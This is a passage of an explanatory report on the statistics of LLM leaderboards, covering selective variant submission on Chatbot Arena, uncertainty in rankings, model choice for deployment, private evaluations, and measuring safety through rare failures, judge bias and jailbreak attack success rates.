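Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4 in April 2025, which Willison quotes, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. This score put it slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public.

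Willison (2025) also reproduces Arena's statement of 8 April, which said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised to appeal to human voters. The statement added that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the site. Neowin reported that the public version ranked below rivals that were months old.

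More votes on the experimental version would not have corrected this error, because they would still have measured the wrong model. The episode also doesn't show how much Meta gained from testing 27 variants, since the researchers had no access to the other variants' scores.

### How much the best of several variants gains

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With two variants it would be about 6 points too high, and with 27 about 20.

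*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 from testing 20 in its main text. These can't both describe variants with the same spread of scores, because the best of 20 should gain more than the best of ten. Arena called the 100 points a product of the simulation, which drew scores from bell curves with an arbitrarily chosen variance and used no data from Arena.

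For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above the average, the scores need a standard deviation of about 65 points (100/1.54). If chance alone produces a standard deviation of 10 points, the true scores must have a standard deviation of about 64 (√(65² − 10²)). Nearly all of the spread would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants.

When variants differ in true score, the top scorer is usually both better and luckier than average. The parts of its lead due to quality and luck are proportional to the variance of the true scores and the variance due to chance, respectively. The next table shows this split for ten variants whose scores each have a standard error of 10 points.

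| Standard deviation of true scores | Top score above the average variant | Real difference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15 points | 0 points | 15 points |
| 10 points | 22 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| 20 points | 34 points | 28 points | 7 points |
| about 64 points | 100 points | 98 points | 2 points |

In the last row, the developer has found a variant that voters actually prefer. The paper counts the whole gain as bias, which makes sense if we want to measure the developer's typical variant. But only the part of the gain that comes from luck is an error in the score of the model people will use. Arena similarly argues that any sizeable boost must come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best one.

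The two sides are much closer on how much luck alone can add to the highest score. With 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes each, every score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The paper multiplies this by √(2 ln 50) to get 17.7 points, but that formula gives an upper limit. The exact average for the highest of 50 is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. Arena estimates about 11 points, which is still more than the seven points between first and second place in November 2026.

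Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that if a developer uses the private scores to decide which variant to release, the published score will still be the highest one. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many variants the developer of a top model had tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

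Selective submission matters most when developers use it unequally. If two developers each publish the best of ten equally good variants, both scores rise by about 15 points and the gap between them stays the same. A third developer with an equally good model but only one submission would be about 15 points behind them.

### Two scores for the same model

The researchers also ran a small test on Arena in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

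Arena correctly objected that the test doesn't show a substantial difference, because the two confidence intervals overlap. The margins of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 15 for the gap, so chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. But the objection doesn't answer the researchers' argument that a developer could have published the higher score. Choosing the higher of two such scores would add about 6 points on average.

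They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred one version, although luck may have widened it.

### How quickly new votes remove the luck

Arena argues that the effect of luck soon disappears because people keep voting. Votes cast after a developer chooses a variant are not part of the selection, so they move the score back towards its true value. If Arena keeps the old votes and counts all votes equally, an error of 11 points from 3,000 votes shrinks to 11 × 3,000/(3,000 + *n*) after *n* new votes.

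| New votes | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 points |
| 2,000 | 6.6 points |
| 3,000 | 5.5 points |
| 9,000 | 2.8 points |
| 27,000 | 1.1 points |

The error is therefore small for a model that has been on the site for months, but not for a new one. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. More than half of the original error would remain at that point.

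Counting only the new votes would remove this error immediately but make the score less precise. By the formula given earlier, the margin of error is about ±10 points with all 5,000 votes and ±15 with only the 2,000 new ones.

New votes correct only the part of a variant's score that came from luck. If a developer chose the variant because it suits Arena's voters, its advantage with those voters is real and will last, even if the variant is no better at other work.

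### Unequal sampling and retired models

Arena doesn't show all models equally often. For each company, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the largest share of a day's battles that any one of its models appeared in. An unreleased Google model was in 52 of the 152 battles that the researchers collected on 31 January 2025, and GPT-4.5 was in 34 of 100 on 28 February. The Allen Institute for AI's largest share was 6 of 175.

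A company with more models has more chances to get an unusually high daily figure, so this measure exaggerates the differences somewhat. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 34% and 3%. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

More battles don't directly raise a model's score, but they make it more precise and give its developer more data.

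According to the audit, Arena had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of retired models contained only 47. The researchers counted a model as retired if it had averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. But 205 and 47 add up to 252, so at least nine of the 205 must have been on the official list. Arena therefore silently removed between 158 and 196 models, which is still most of the leaderboard.

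The retirement rate was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source ones.

Removing models can make a ranking less accurate if users' prompts change afterwards. The share of Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Suppose a hypothetical model wins 60% of its battles in Russian and 45% in other languages. It would win about 45% overall with the early mix and about 47% with the later one, which would raise its score by roughly 15 points. If Arena retired the model early, its listed score would not include this gain.

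A similar effect appeared in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. But the models' abilities were very uneven. One model, for example, had a 90% chance of beating another on the first task and a 20% chance on the second. The simulation shows that removals can reorder a leaderboard, but it doesn't measure how much they changed Arena's.

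### What developers gain from the data

A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt the model receives and can use those prompts to improve later models. The audit estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Testing more variants brings in more data. The researchers' share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

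Arena said that the paper undercounted open models and that they made up 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as open. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of that data in the training mix. They used an LLM judge to compare each version with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard.

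| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena answered that Arena-Hard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result is not evidence about a model's score on Arena. The experiment also had no version trained on ordinary conversations from another source, so some of the gain might come from training on open-ended chat in general, which many developers can get elsewhere.

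The researchers have better evidence that old prompts help predict new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. Developers with more data can see more of these prompts in advance, but the study doesn't show how many points this adds to their scores.

### What Arena has changed

The audit made five main recommendations. The next table compares them with the policy that Arena published in 2026.

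| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score and allow no withdrawals | Developers get the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the limits of Arena's system |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or worse and more expensive than others |
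| Choose the battles that reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

Arena has become more open about retired models, but it still allows selective submission. Its policy doesn't fix the number of variants a developer may test or require developers to disclose how many they tested. A developer can't withdraw a model once Arena has begun testing it as a public release.

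Arena has also addressed the problem behind the Llama 4 episode. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they have enough new votes. The policy doesn't specify how many are enough, or whether the old votes still count afterwards. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to include only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason for this in its changelog.

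Arena's sampling rules have become slightly less specific. The April version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave more frequent sampling of new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. The later version mentions adjustments for user experience and leaderboard integrity but omits this example.

### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Readers usually don't know how many variants a developer tested, so they can't calculate how much to subtract from a model's score for luck. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants there could have been before a published lead would stop being statistically significant.

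The benefit of testing more variants depends on how similarly luck affects their scores. On a static benchmark, identical copies would get the same score, apart from any randomness in their answers, so testing 27 of them would be no better than testing one. Variants that fail on different questions provide more separate chances of a lucky score. On Arena, even identical copies can score differently because they get different prompts and voters, as the Aya test showed.

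Suppose the developer's *k* variants are all exactly as good as the rival model. The chance that the best of them leads the rival by at least *z* standard errors is the average, over all values of *H*, of

1 − Φ((*z* − √*r* × *H*)/√(1 − *r*))^*k*.

*H* is the luck that all the variants share, drawn from a standard bell curve. *r* is the correlation between their leads over the rival, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from that curve falls below *x*. For a given *H*, raising Φ to the power *k* gives the chance that every variant's lead stays below *z*. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one lead reaches *z*.

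For example, a single variant has a 2.3% chance of leading by two standard errors. With 27 variants, the chance is still 2.3% if *r* is 1, but it rises to 46% if *r* is 0. In Yang and Chen's illustrative cases, 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. A lead would then have to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors to be significant, compared with 1.6 for a single variant.

Pooling questions from different benchmarks can overstate the correlation between variants of a model on a leaderboard. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 when they weighted the benchmarks equally, as the leaderboard they studied does. GSM8K has more sampling error because it is smaller,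 so it produced 91% of the variance in the equally weighted score, and the variants were much less alike on it.

The correlation also depends on the population of questions. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions. An assumption about how alike the variants are therefore makes sense only if it specifies which new questions the ranking should cover.

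### The Open LLM Leaderboard audit

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions. They examined 394 cases in which a model ranked just above one from another developer. In 391 of these, the lead was not statistically significant even before they allowed for any hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

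Ordinary sampling error was enough to explain the lead in nearly all of these comparisons, so hidden variants were a secondary problem for them. But neighbours in a long table are the hardest models to separate, and a model in tenth place may still be clearly better than one in 200th.

Only the top three models had significant leads. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. The next table shows how many hidden variants this lead could withstand, allowing for uncertainty in the standard error and in the correlation with the rival.

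| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Most hidden variants the lead could withstand |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |
| 0.99 | at least 100 |

The lead would withstand 27 variants, the number the audit found for Meta on Arena, only if the minimum correlation were at least 0.85. That is higher than the minimum in any model family for which Yang and Chen measured this kind of combined score. There is no evidence that this model's developer tested 27 variants, so the result shows only how the lead would hold up if it had.

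A simpler version of the calculation works for Arena. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Muse Wonder in November 2026 had a p-value of 0.0036. Bonferroni's correction multiplies this by the number of variants, so the lead would remain significant at the 5% level with up to 13 hidden variants. Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5, with a p-value of 0.0002, would remain significant with more than 200 hidden variants. These figures assume that Google used all of Carbon's votes to choose the variant. Any votes cast after that choice would make the leads more secure.

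Both calculations assume that the developer fixed the list of variants before seeing any scores. But a developer may use the results from one variant to build the next, and Arena shares conversation data with developers to help them improve unreleased models. Yang and Chen's guarantee doesn't cover this case. They suggest that leaderboards ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they chose them, or retest the selected model on separate data.

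## Using rankings to choose a model or set a deployment threshold

A ranking that can't identify the best model may still be good enough for some decisions. The table lists five common decisions and whether a rank interval can support each one.

| Decision | What the buyer needs to know | Can a rank interval support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop weak models | Whether a model's best possible rank is still too low | Yes |
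| Make a shortlist | Which models could be in the top few | Yes, if the intervals are simultaneous |
| Name one winner | Whether one model beats all the others | Only if its interval contains just first place |
| Switch after an update | Whether the new version beats the old one by enough to repay the cost of switching | No |
| Pass a fixed mark | Whether the model's true score is above the mark | No |

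A buyer who wants a top-ten model can rule out any model whose best possible rank is 11th or worse. Because a shortlist depends on many models at once, Avelar Menendez and colleagues recommend simultaneous intervals for such decisions.

Rankings rarely give enough evidence to name a single best model. *SALUS* (2026) found that on BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, the top system's lead over each of the next 20 fell short of the 95% threshold.

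After an update, the buyer needs to compare the two versions directly, looking at newly failed tasks as well as the average gain. In the earlier example of two models tested on the same 500 tasks, the better model fails 15 that the other solves. If it were an update of the other model, it would raise the average score but fail almost 4% of the tasks the old version solved.

### What a wrong choice costs

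Not knowing which of two models is better often matters little to a buyer, because models are hardest to tell apart when they are nearly equal. If the true gap between two models is *d* and its standard error is *s*, a buyer who picks the higher score gets the worse model with probability Φ(−*d*/*s*), where Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier. The average loss is *d* times that probability. The next table uses a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, as in the 500-task example.

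| True gap | Chance of picking the worse model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 47% | 0.05 points |
| 1 point | 22% | 0.22 points |
| 2 points | 6% | 0.12 points |
| 4 points | 0.1% | less than 0.01 points |

The average loss is at most about 0.17 × *s*, or 0.22 points here. With more candidates it can be larger, up to about 0.7 points if one of ten models is better than nine equal rivals.

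Gaps on Arena can be small even between distant ranks. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that only 50 points separated the top 50 models in May 2026. First place would therefore beat 50th in about 57% of battles. (The paper gives 53%, but its conversion formula doesn't match Arena's scale.)

When two models are close in quality, the choice can depend on price or speed. The break-even gap in success rate is the cheaper model's saving per task divided by the cost of a failed task. If the cheaper model saves one cent per task and a failure costs $2, the better model has to succeed on at least 0.5 percentage points more tasks to be worth its price. If a failure costs $50, a gap of 0.02 points is enough, but few evaluations could measure a gap that small.

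### Models that are close and models that might be

The break-even gap is one way to set a margin of practical indifference, the largest difference a buyer would ignore. Neuhof and Benjamini used two percentage points in their MMLU example. They recommend setting the margin in advance from knowledge of the field, or choosing it on one part of the data and testing the models on another.

To show that two models are close, the whole confidence interval for the gap between them has to lie inside a chosen margin. The interval is usually 90%, which leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. A test that finds no significant difference isn't enough, because it may have had too few tasks to detect one. These four invented cases use a margin of two points.

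| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.1 | Close, with no clear order |
| 1.0 points | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Different, but close enough to ignore |
| 1.0 points | 2.0 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Not shown to differ or to be close |
| 4.0 points | 0.8 | 2.7 to 5.3 | Different by more than the margin |

Overlapping rank intervals are compatible with any of the first three cases, even when the intervals use a margin. For example, if neither model is significantly more than two points better than the other, they may be nearly equal or the test may be too small to detect a larger difference.

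Showing that two models are close takes a lot of data. If two equally good models get different results on 8% of tasks, an evaluator needs about 1,700 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that they are within two points of each other. Showing that they are within one point, with the same chance of success, takes about 6,900.

A buyer doesn't always need this proof. Someone choosing between two new models can take the cheaper one and accept a small average loss. But a hospital that wants a cheaper replacement for a model it has already validated needs evidence that the new model is not worse by more than the margin. It doesn't matter if the new model is much better.

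### Why a rank can't serve as a pass mark

A rule such as "use only a top-three model" would have accepted Muse Wonder in mid-November 2026 and rejected it a week later, only because Gemini 4 Neon had entered above it. The rule can also be too lenient, because the best of several poor models still ranks first. Thresholds, including safety thresholds, should therefore be based on scores on a fixed test.

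The score also has to clear the mark by enough to allow for sampling error. Suppose a company requires a model to handle at least 80% of its customer requests correctly, and a candidate gets 82% on 500 test requests. The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/500), or 1.72 percentage points. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the score minus 1.645 standard errors:

82 − 1.645 × 1.72 = 79.2%.

The candidate doesn't clear the mark. With the same score on about 1,000 requests, the lower bound would just reach 80%. (The Wilson method, which is more accurate, gives a bound of 79.0% for 500 requests and requires about 1,080.)

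A model that really succeeds 82% of the time would still fail a 1,000-item test about half the time.

| Test items | Lower bound for a score of 82% | Lowest score that passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 82% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.7% | 86.0% | 18% |
| 500 | 79.2% | 82.8% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 82.0% | 52% |
| 2,300 | 80.7% | 81.3% | 80% |

The 5% error rate applies to one model tested once. If a company tests ten models that are all exactly at the mark, each on its own sample of requests, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The chance is lower if all ten answer the same requests, because their errors overlap. Retesting a failed model until it passes creates the same problem.

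### When users want different things

A company may need to serve people who disagree about what a good answer is. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. Sixty percent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. Each model beats every later one in 60% of battles, so Bradley–Terry also ranks them from a to f. If the company offers the top three, 40% of its users get only the three models they like least.

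The battle results alone can't reveal this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population where every pair of models has the same win rate as in the first, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Distinguishing the two populations requires several votes from each user and a record of who cast them.

Their remedy is a rule called local stability. A list of *k* models is locally stable if, for every model left out, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to everything on the list. The list a, b, c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and the limit is 33%. The list a, b, f passes. But the rule doesn't protect every large minority. On a list of two, the limit is 50%, so a and b would pass even though 40% of users dislike both.

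Haghtalab and colleagues also designed a voting method that builds the list in rounds, each time looking for models that suit users poorly served by the earlier choices. Its mathematical guarantee is weak. For a list of *k* models, the share of users who prefer any given excluded model to the whole list is at most about 16/*k*, which is uninformative when *k* is 16 or less. The method did much better than this in simulations based on Arena data for 20 models, where two versions of it satisfied the stability rule at every list length. The Bradley–Terry top four and top five both broke the rule when users' tastes clustered tightly around the type of prompt, and the top five also broke it when the clustering was moderate.

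Each simulated user represented one type of prompt, but a real person may want help with both code and poetry, so the simulation doesn't show how many real users Arena's ranking serves badly. The method would also be hard to use on Arena because it must choose each user's comparisons adaptively and needs more comparisons for longer lists, while Arena's users typically cast only a few votes.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* chooses a small portfolio of rankings or models. It fits 389 rankings to Arena votes from different languages and tasks. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winning model at least a set chance of winning, such as 65%. Five of the rankings together cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking.

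This gap greatly overstates how much users disagree. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it, and the ranking is picked after the vote is known. If people chose between models A and B by tossing a coin, one ranking that strongly favours A and another that strongly favours B would together cover every vote, even though the votes reflect no differences in taste. At the 65% threshold, the five chosen rankings come from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. A buyer would have to know in advance which of these fits an English-speaking customer.

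The paper also reports that six selected models cover 39% or 61% of votes, depending on the selection method, while the global top six cover 21%. But these figures don't seem to be on the same scale, because DeepSeek R1 alone covers 29.5% in one list, while the global top six, which include it, cover only 20.9%.

Three of the global top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding the second raises coverage by only 0.7 percentage points. This suggests that a buyer who wants a varied shortlist should usually take one model from each family.

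### Choosing a model for each prompt

A company can also use a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models on four benchmarks. A perfect router, which would always pick a model that answered correctly if there was one, would have beaten the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points. The best real router achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain.

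*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found a large gap between real and perfect routers. With 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as a simple rule that used the best model for each dataset. Their gains probably came mostly from recognising broad types of task, such as mathematics or code. On questions that at most three models could answer, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time. In a separate test with 13 large models, several routers, including a commercial one, failed to beat the best single model.

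Having more models to choose from doesn't necessarily help. In *Routeability Before Routing*, Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026) tested a simple router that predicted the score of each of 66 models from the prompt. The router did worse than the best single model on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of hard mathematics problems, Omni-MATH, it did 1.4 points better, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

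Ties help explain why routing is difficult. On GPQA, a perfect router would gain 19 points, almost as much as on Omni-MATH. But on a typical GPQA question, more than half the models tied for the best score, and only 1.1% of questions had a single best model, so a router has little to learn from these results.

The evidence supports routing tasks by type when different models have confirmed leads on different types and a program can recognise the type before any model answers. Earlier results on how ranks depend on the prompt suggest candidate types, such as code and creative writing. The router should then beat the best single model on prompts that were not used to build the router or choose that model. Otherwise, one good model is simpler and probably just as accurate.

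### How well public rankings predict private results

A few recent studies compare public rankings with results on data that developers couldn't see. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares a ranking based on public data with one that also includes internal government data. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 for summarising documents and 0.88 for answering questions, but 41% of models moved five or more places on question answering, and the higher-ranked models moved more. Both rankings include the public data, so a ranking based only on the internal data would probably agree less with the public one.

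On BIRD, Kendall's tau between the rankings on the public development set and the hidden test set was 0.66 for the top 30 systems, so about one pair of systems in six changed order.

The evidence on agents is mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. For planning, public and hidden ranks had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams, although hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. For carrying out the work, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams. With so few teams, the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the true relationship could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive.

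None of these studies measured results with real customers, who may change their behaviour to suit the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives an invented example. Two models both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the stronger one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the weaker one on 30%. Every user's first request is routine. The second is difficult for 8 in 9 users of the stronger model, but for only 1 in 9 users of the weaker one. As a result, the stronger model has a lower overall success rate, 81% compared with 87%.

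A benchmark would rank the stronger model first, but a live trial that counted successes would rank it second because the stronger model is given harder work. The benchmark is the better guide to ability because both models get the same requests. The trial shows how often users will see a failure.

### Running a private evaluation

Public rankings are therefore most useful for making a shortlist, which a buyer can then test on their own work. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on 80 tasks, reports that models adjacent or even tied in the overall ranking sometimes differ by 100 percentage points on a single task. Such gaps are unsurprising when one model solves a task and the other doesn't, but they matter to a buyer whose work is mostly a few kinds of task.

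1. **Fix the rule.** Before seeing any results, write down the margin of indifference, any pass mark, and the lead that would repay the cost of switching.
2. **Sample prompts.** Draw them at random from real work and divide them into one set for choosing and another for confirming. Past prompts may contain too few difficult requests if users have learned what the current model can't do, so add some of these and report their results separately.
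3. **Run the models.** Give the current model and three to five candidates the same prompts, and record the price and speed of each.
4. **Judge the answers.** Where no automatic check exists, compare answers in pairs without the models' names and in both orders. Use at least two LLM judges from different companies, and have people label a random sample of the same pairs to check and correct the judges.
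5. **Choose one candidate.** Apply the rule to the differences between models on the same prompts.
6. **Confirm the choice.** Test the chosen candidate against the current model on the second set, and use that set only once.

The human labels matter because LLM judges can be less reliable than specialists. Patel and colleagues cite a study of 30 maintenance scenarios in which an LLM judge's reliability was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between people, where 1 is perfect agreement.

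Suppose a buyer uses model P and is considering Q and the cheaper R. The buyer will choose R unless Q is significantly more than two points better, and will switch from P only if the lower bound on the new model's lead over P is above one point. On the first 400 prompts, Q leads R by one point, with a standard error of 1.6, so the buyer chooses R. R leads P by five points, but luck may have helped it win.

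On 600 fresh prompts, R leads P by four points, and the two get different results on 15% of prompts. The standard error of the lead is 1.6 points, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is 4 − 1.645 × 1.6, or about 1.4 points. The buyer can switch to R without knowing whether Q or R is better.

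## Using rankings to compare the safety of models

Safety comparisons usually involve failures that are much rarer and more harmful than mishandled customer requests, where a few more failures make a model only slightly worse. A model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests would still comply with a thousand out of a million. The worst case also matters more than the average, because people seeking a harmful answer can keep trying until they find a request that works. Safety tests rarely have an answer key, so a judge has to decide what counts as harmful.

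### How many trials it takes to measure rare failures

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 300 trials. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of this result (0.99³⁰⁰), so the trials can't rule out a rate of about 1%. In general, *n* trials without a failure put a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

Comparing two models takes more data. If model A fails 3 of 300 trials and model B fails 8, B's measured failure rate is almost three times A's (2.7% versus 1%). This result doesn't show which model is safer, because 11 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time.

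| Failure rate | Trials without a failure needed to show the rate is lower | Trials per model to distinguish it from twice the rate, 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 200 |
| 1% | 299 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 235,000 |

The last column assumes that the two models fail independently. If both answer the same prompts and B fails on every prompt that A fails, about 800 prompts are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%.

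Evaluators can also use harder prompts. If these raise the two failure rates from 1% and 2% to 10% and 20%, about 200 trials per model are enough to tell the models apart. But the result applies to the harder prompts, and the models may rank differently on ordinary ones.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a related limit for calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy). To detect a calibration error as large as the model's error rate, the sample must be large enough that the model is expected to make at least about one error. For a model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers, that means at least about 1,000 answers with correct labels. Wang also proves that without such labels, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration, however capable the judge.

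Wang concludes that typical improvements on 7 of 11 well-known benchmarks are too small to verify, but this applies only to claims about calibration. On MMLU, the smallest verifiable difference was nearly five times as large for calibration as for accuracy. Harm rates, like accuracy, are simple proportions, so the table above is a better guide to them than Wang's conclusion.

### When the judge makes more mistakes on one model

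If *h* is a model's true harm rate, *c* is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and *f* is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate is on average

*c* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*).

When harm is rare, nearly all answers are safe, so even if the judge wrongly flags only a small fraction *f* of them, these false alarms can outnumber the real failures. In this invented example, *f* is higher for model A, perhaps because A discusses dangerous topics in more detail before refusing.

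| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 90% | 90% |
| Safe answers the judge wrongly flags | 3% | 1% |
| Measured harm rate | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Flagged answers that are really harmful | 23% | 65% |

A is twice as safe as B but appears less safe, even though the judge is right about 97% of A's answers and 99% of B's. With 10,000 answers from each model, the measured gap would be more than four standard errors, so a significance test would strongly support the wrong order.

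Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the same formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still compare them wrongly. In their example, both models have a true harm rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. It measures a harm rate of 46% for one model, because it misses more harmful answers than it wrongly flags safe ones, and 60% for the other, where it does the reverse. They also cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model it evaluates.

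People can correct much of this error by reviewing only the flagged answers. In the example with 10,000 answers per model, they would check about 665 answers and confirm about 90 harmful ones from A and 180 from B, which restores the right order. This works because the judge catches the same share of each model's harmful answers. Checking that assumption is harder, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would contain only about one harmful answer from A and two from B.

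### Apologies and other superficial features

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether features unrelated to safety sway LLM judges. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts on topics such as self-harm and misinformation, and 11 judge models, mostly from 2024. In one test, they added an apology and a sentence of refusal to the start of an answer but left the rest unchanged. The judge then compared the two versions, which should have tied. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version's wins exceeded its losses by 97% of all comparisons.

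The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 1 point with Command R Plus, but lowered it by 8 points with Command R. Cohere, whose researchers wrote the paper, makes both Command R models. Real models differ less than this in how often they apologise, so the bias in an ordinary comparison should be smaller, though it could still determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

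Swapping the order of the answers changed win rates by up to 29 points. Showing the judge each pair in both orders largely cancels that bias, but it doesn't cancel the effect of an apology in an answer on the judge's verdict.

Judges that agreed closely with people could still be swayed by apologies and answer order. A panel of three judges with opposing biases did better than most single judges, but both still affected it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer.

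### When attack success rates are comparable

Many safety tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which testers get the model to comply. This rate depends on how many tries the testers have at each request. If each try independently has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

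Allowing more tries per request can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of complying with any harmful request on each independent try, while model B always complies with 5% of the requests and never with the rest. Model A complies with fewer requests on the first try, but after three tries it is expected to have complied at least once with about 5.9% of them, while model B remains at 5%.

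| Tries per request | Model A's rate | Model B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |

Model A is safer against a user who asks once, and model B against one who keeps asking. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of user the test should represent before ranking the models.

Published comparisons don't always give each method the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the older one had a single answer, so the figures don't show which method is more effective.

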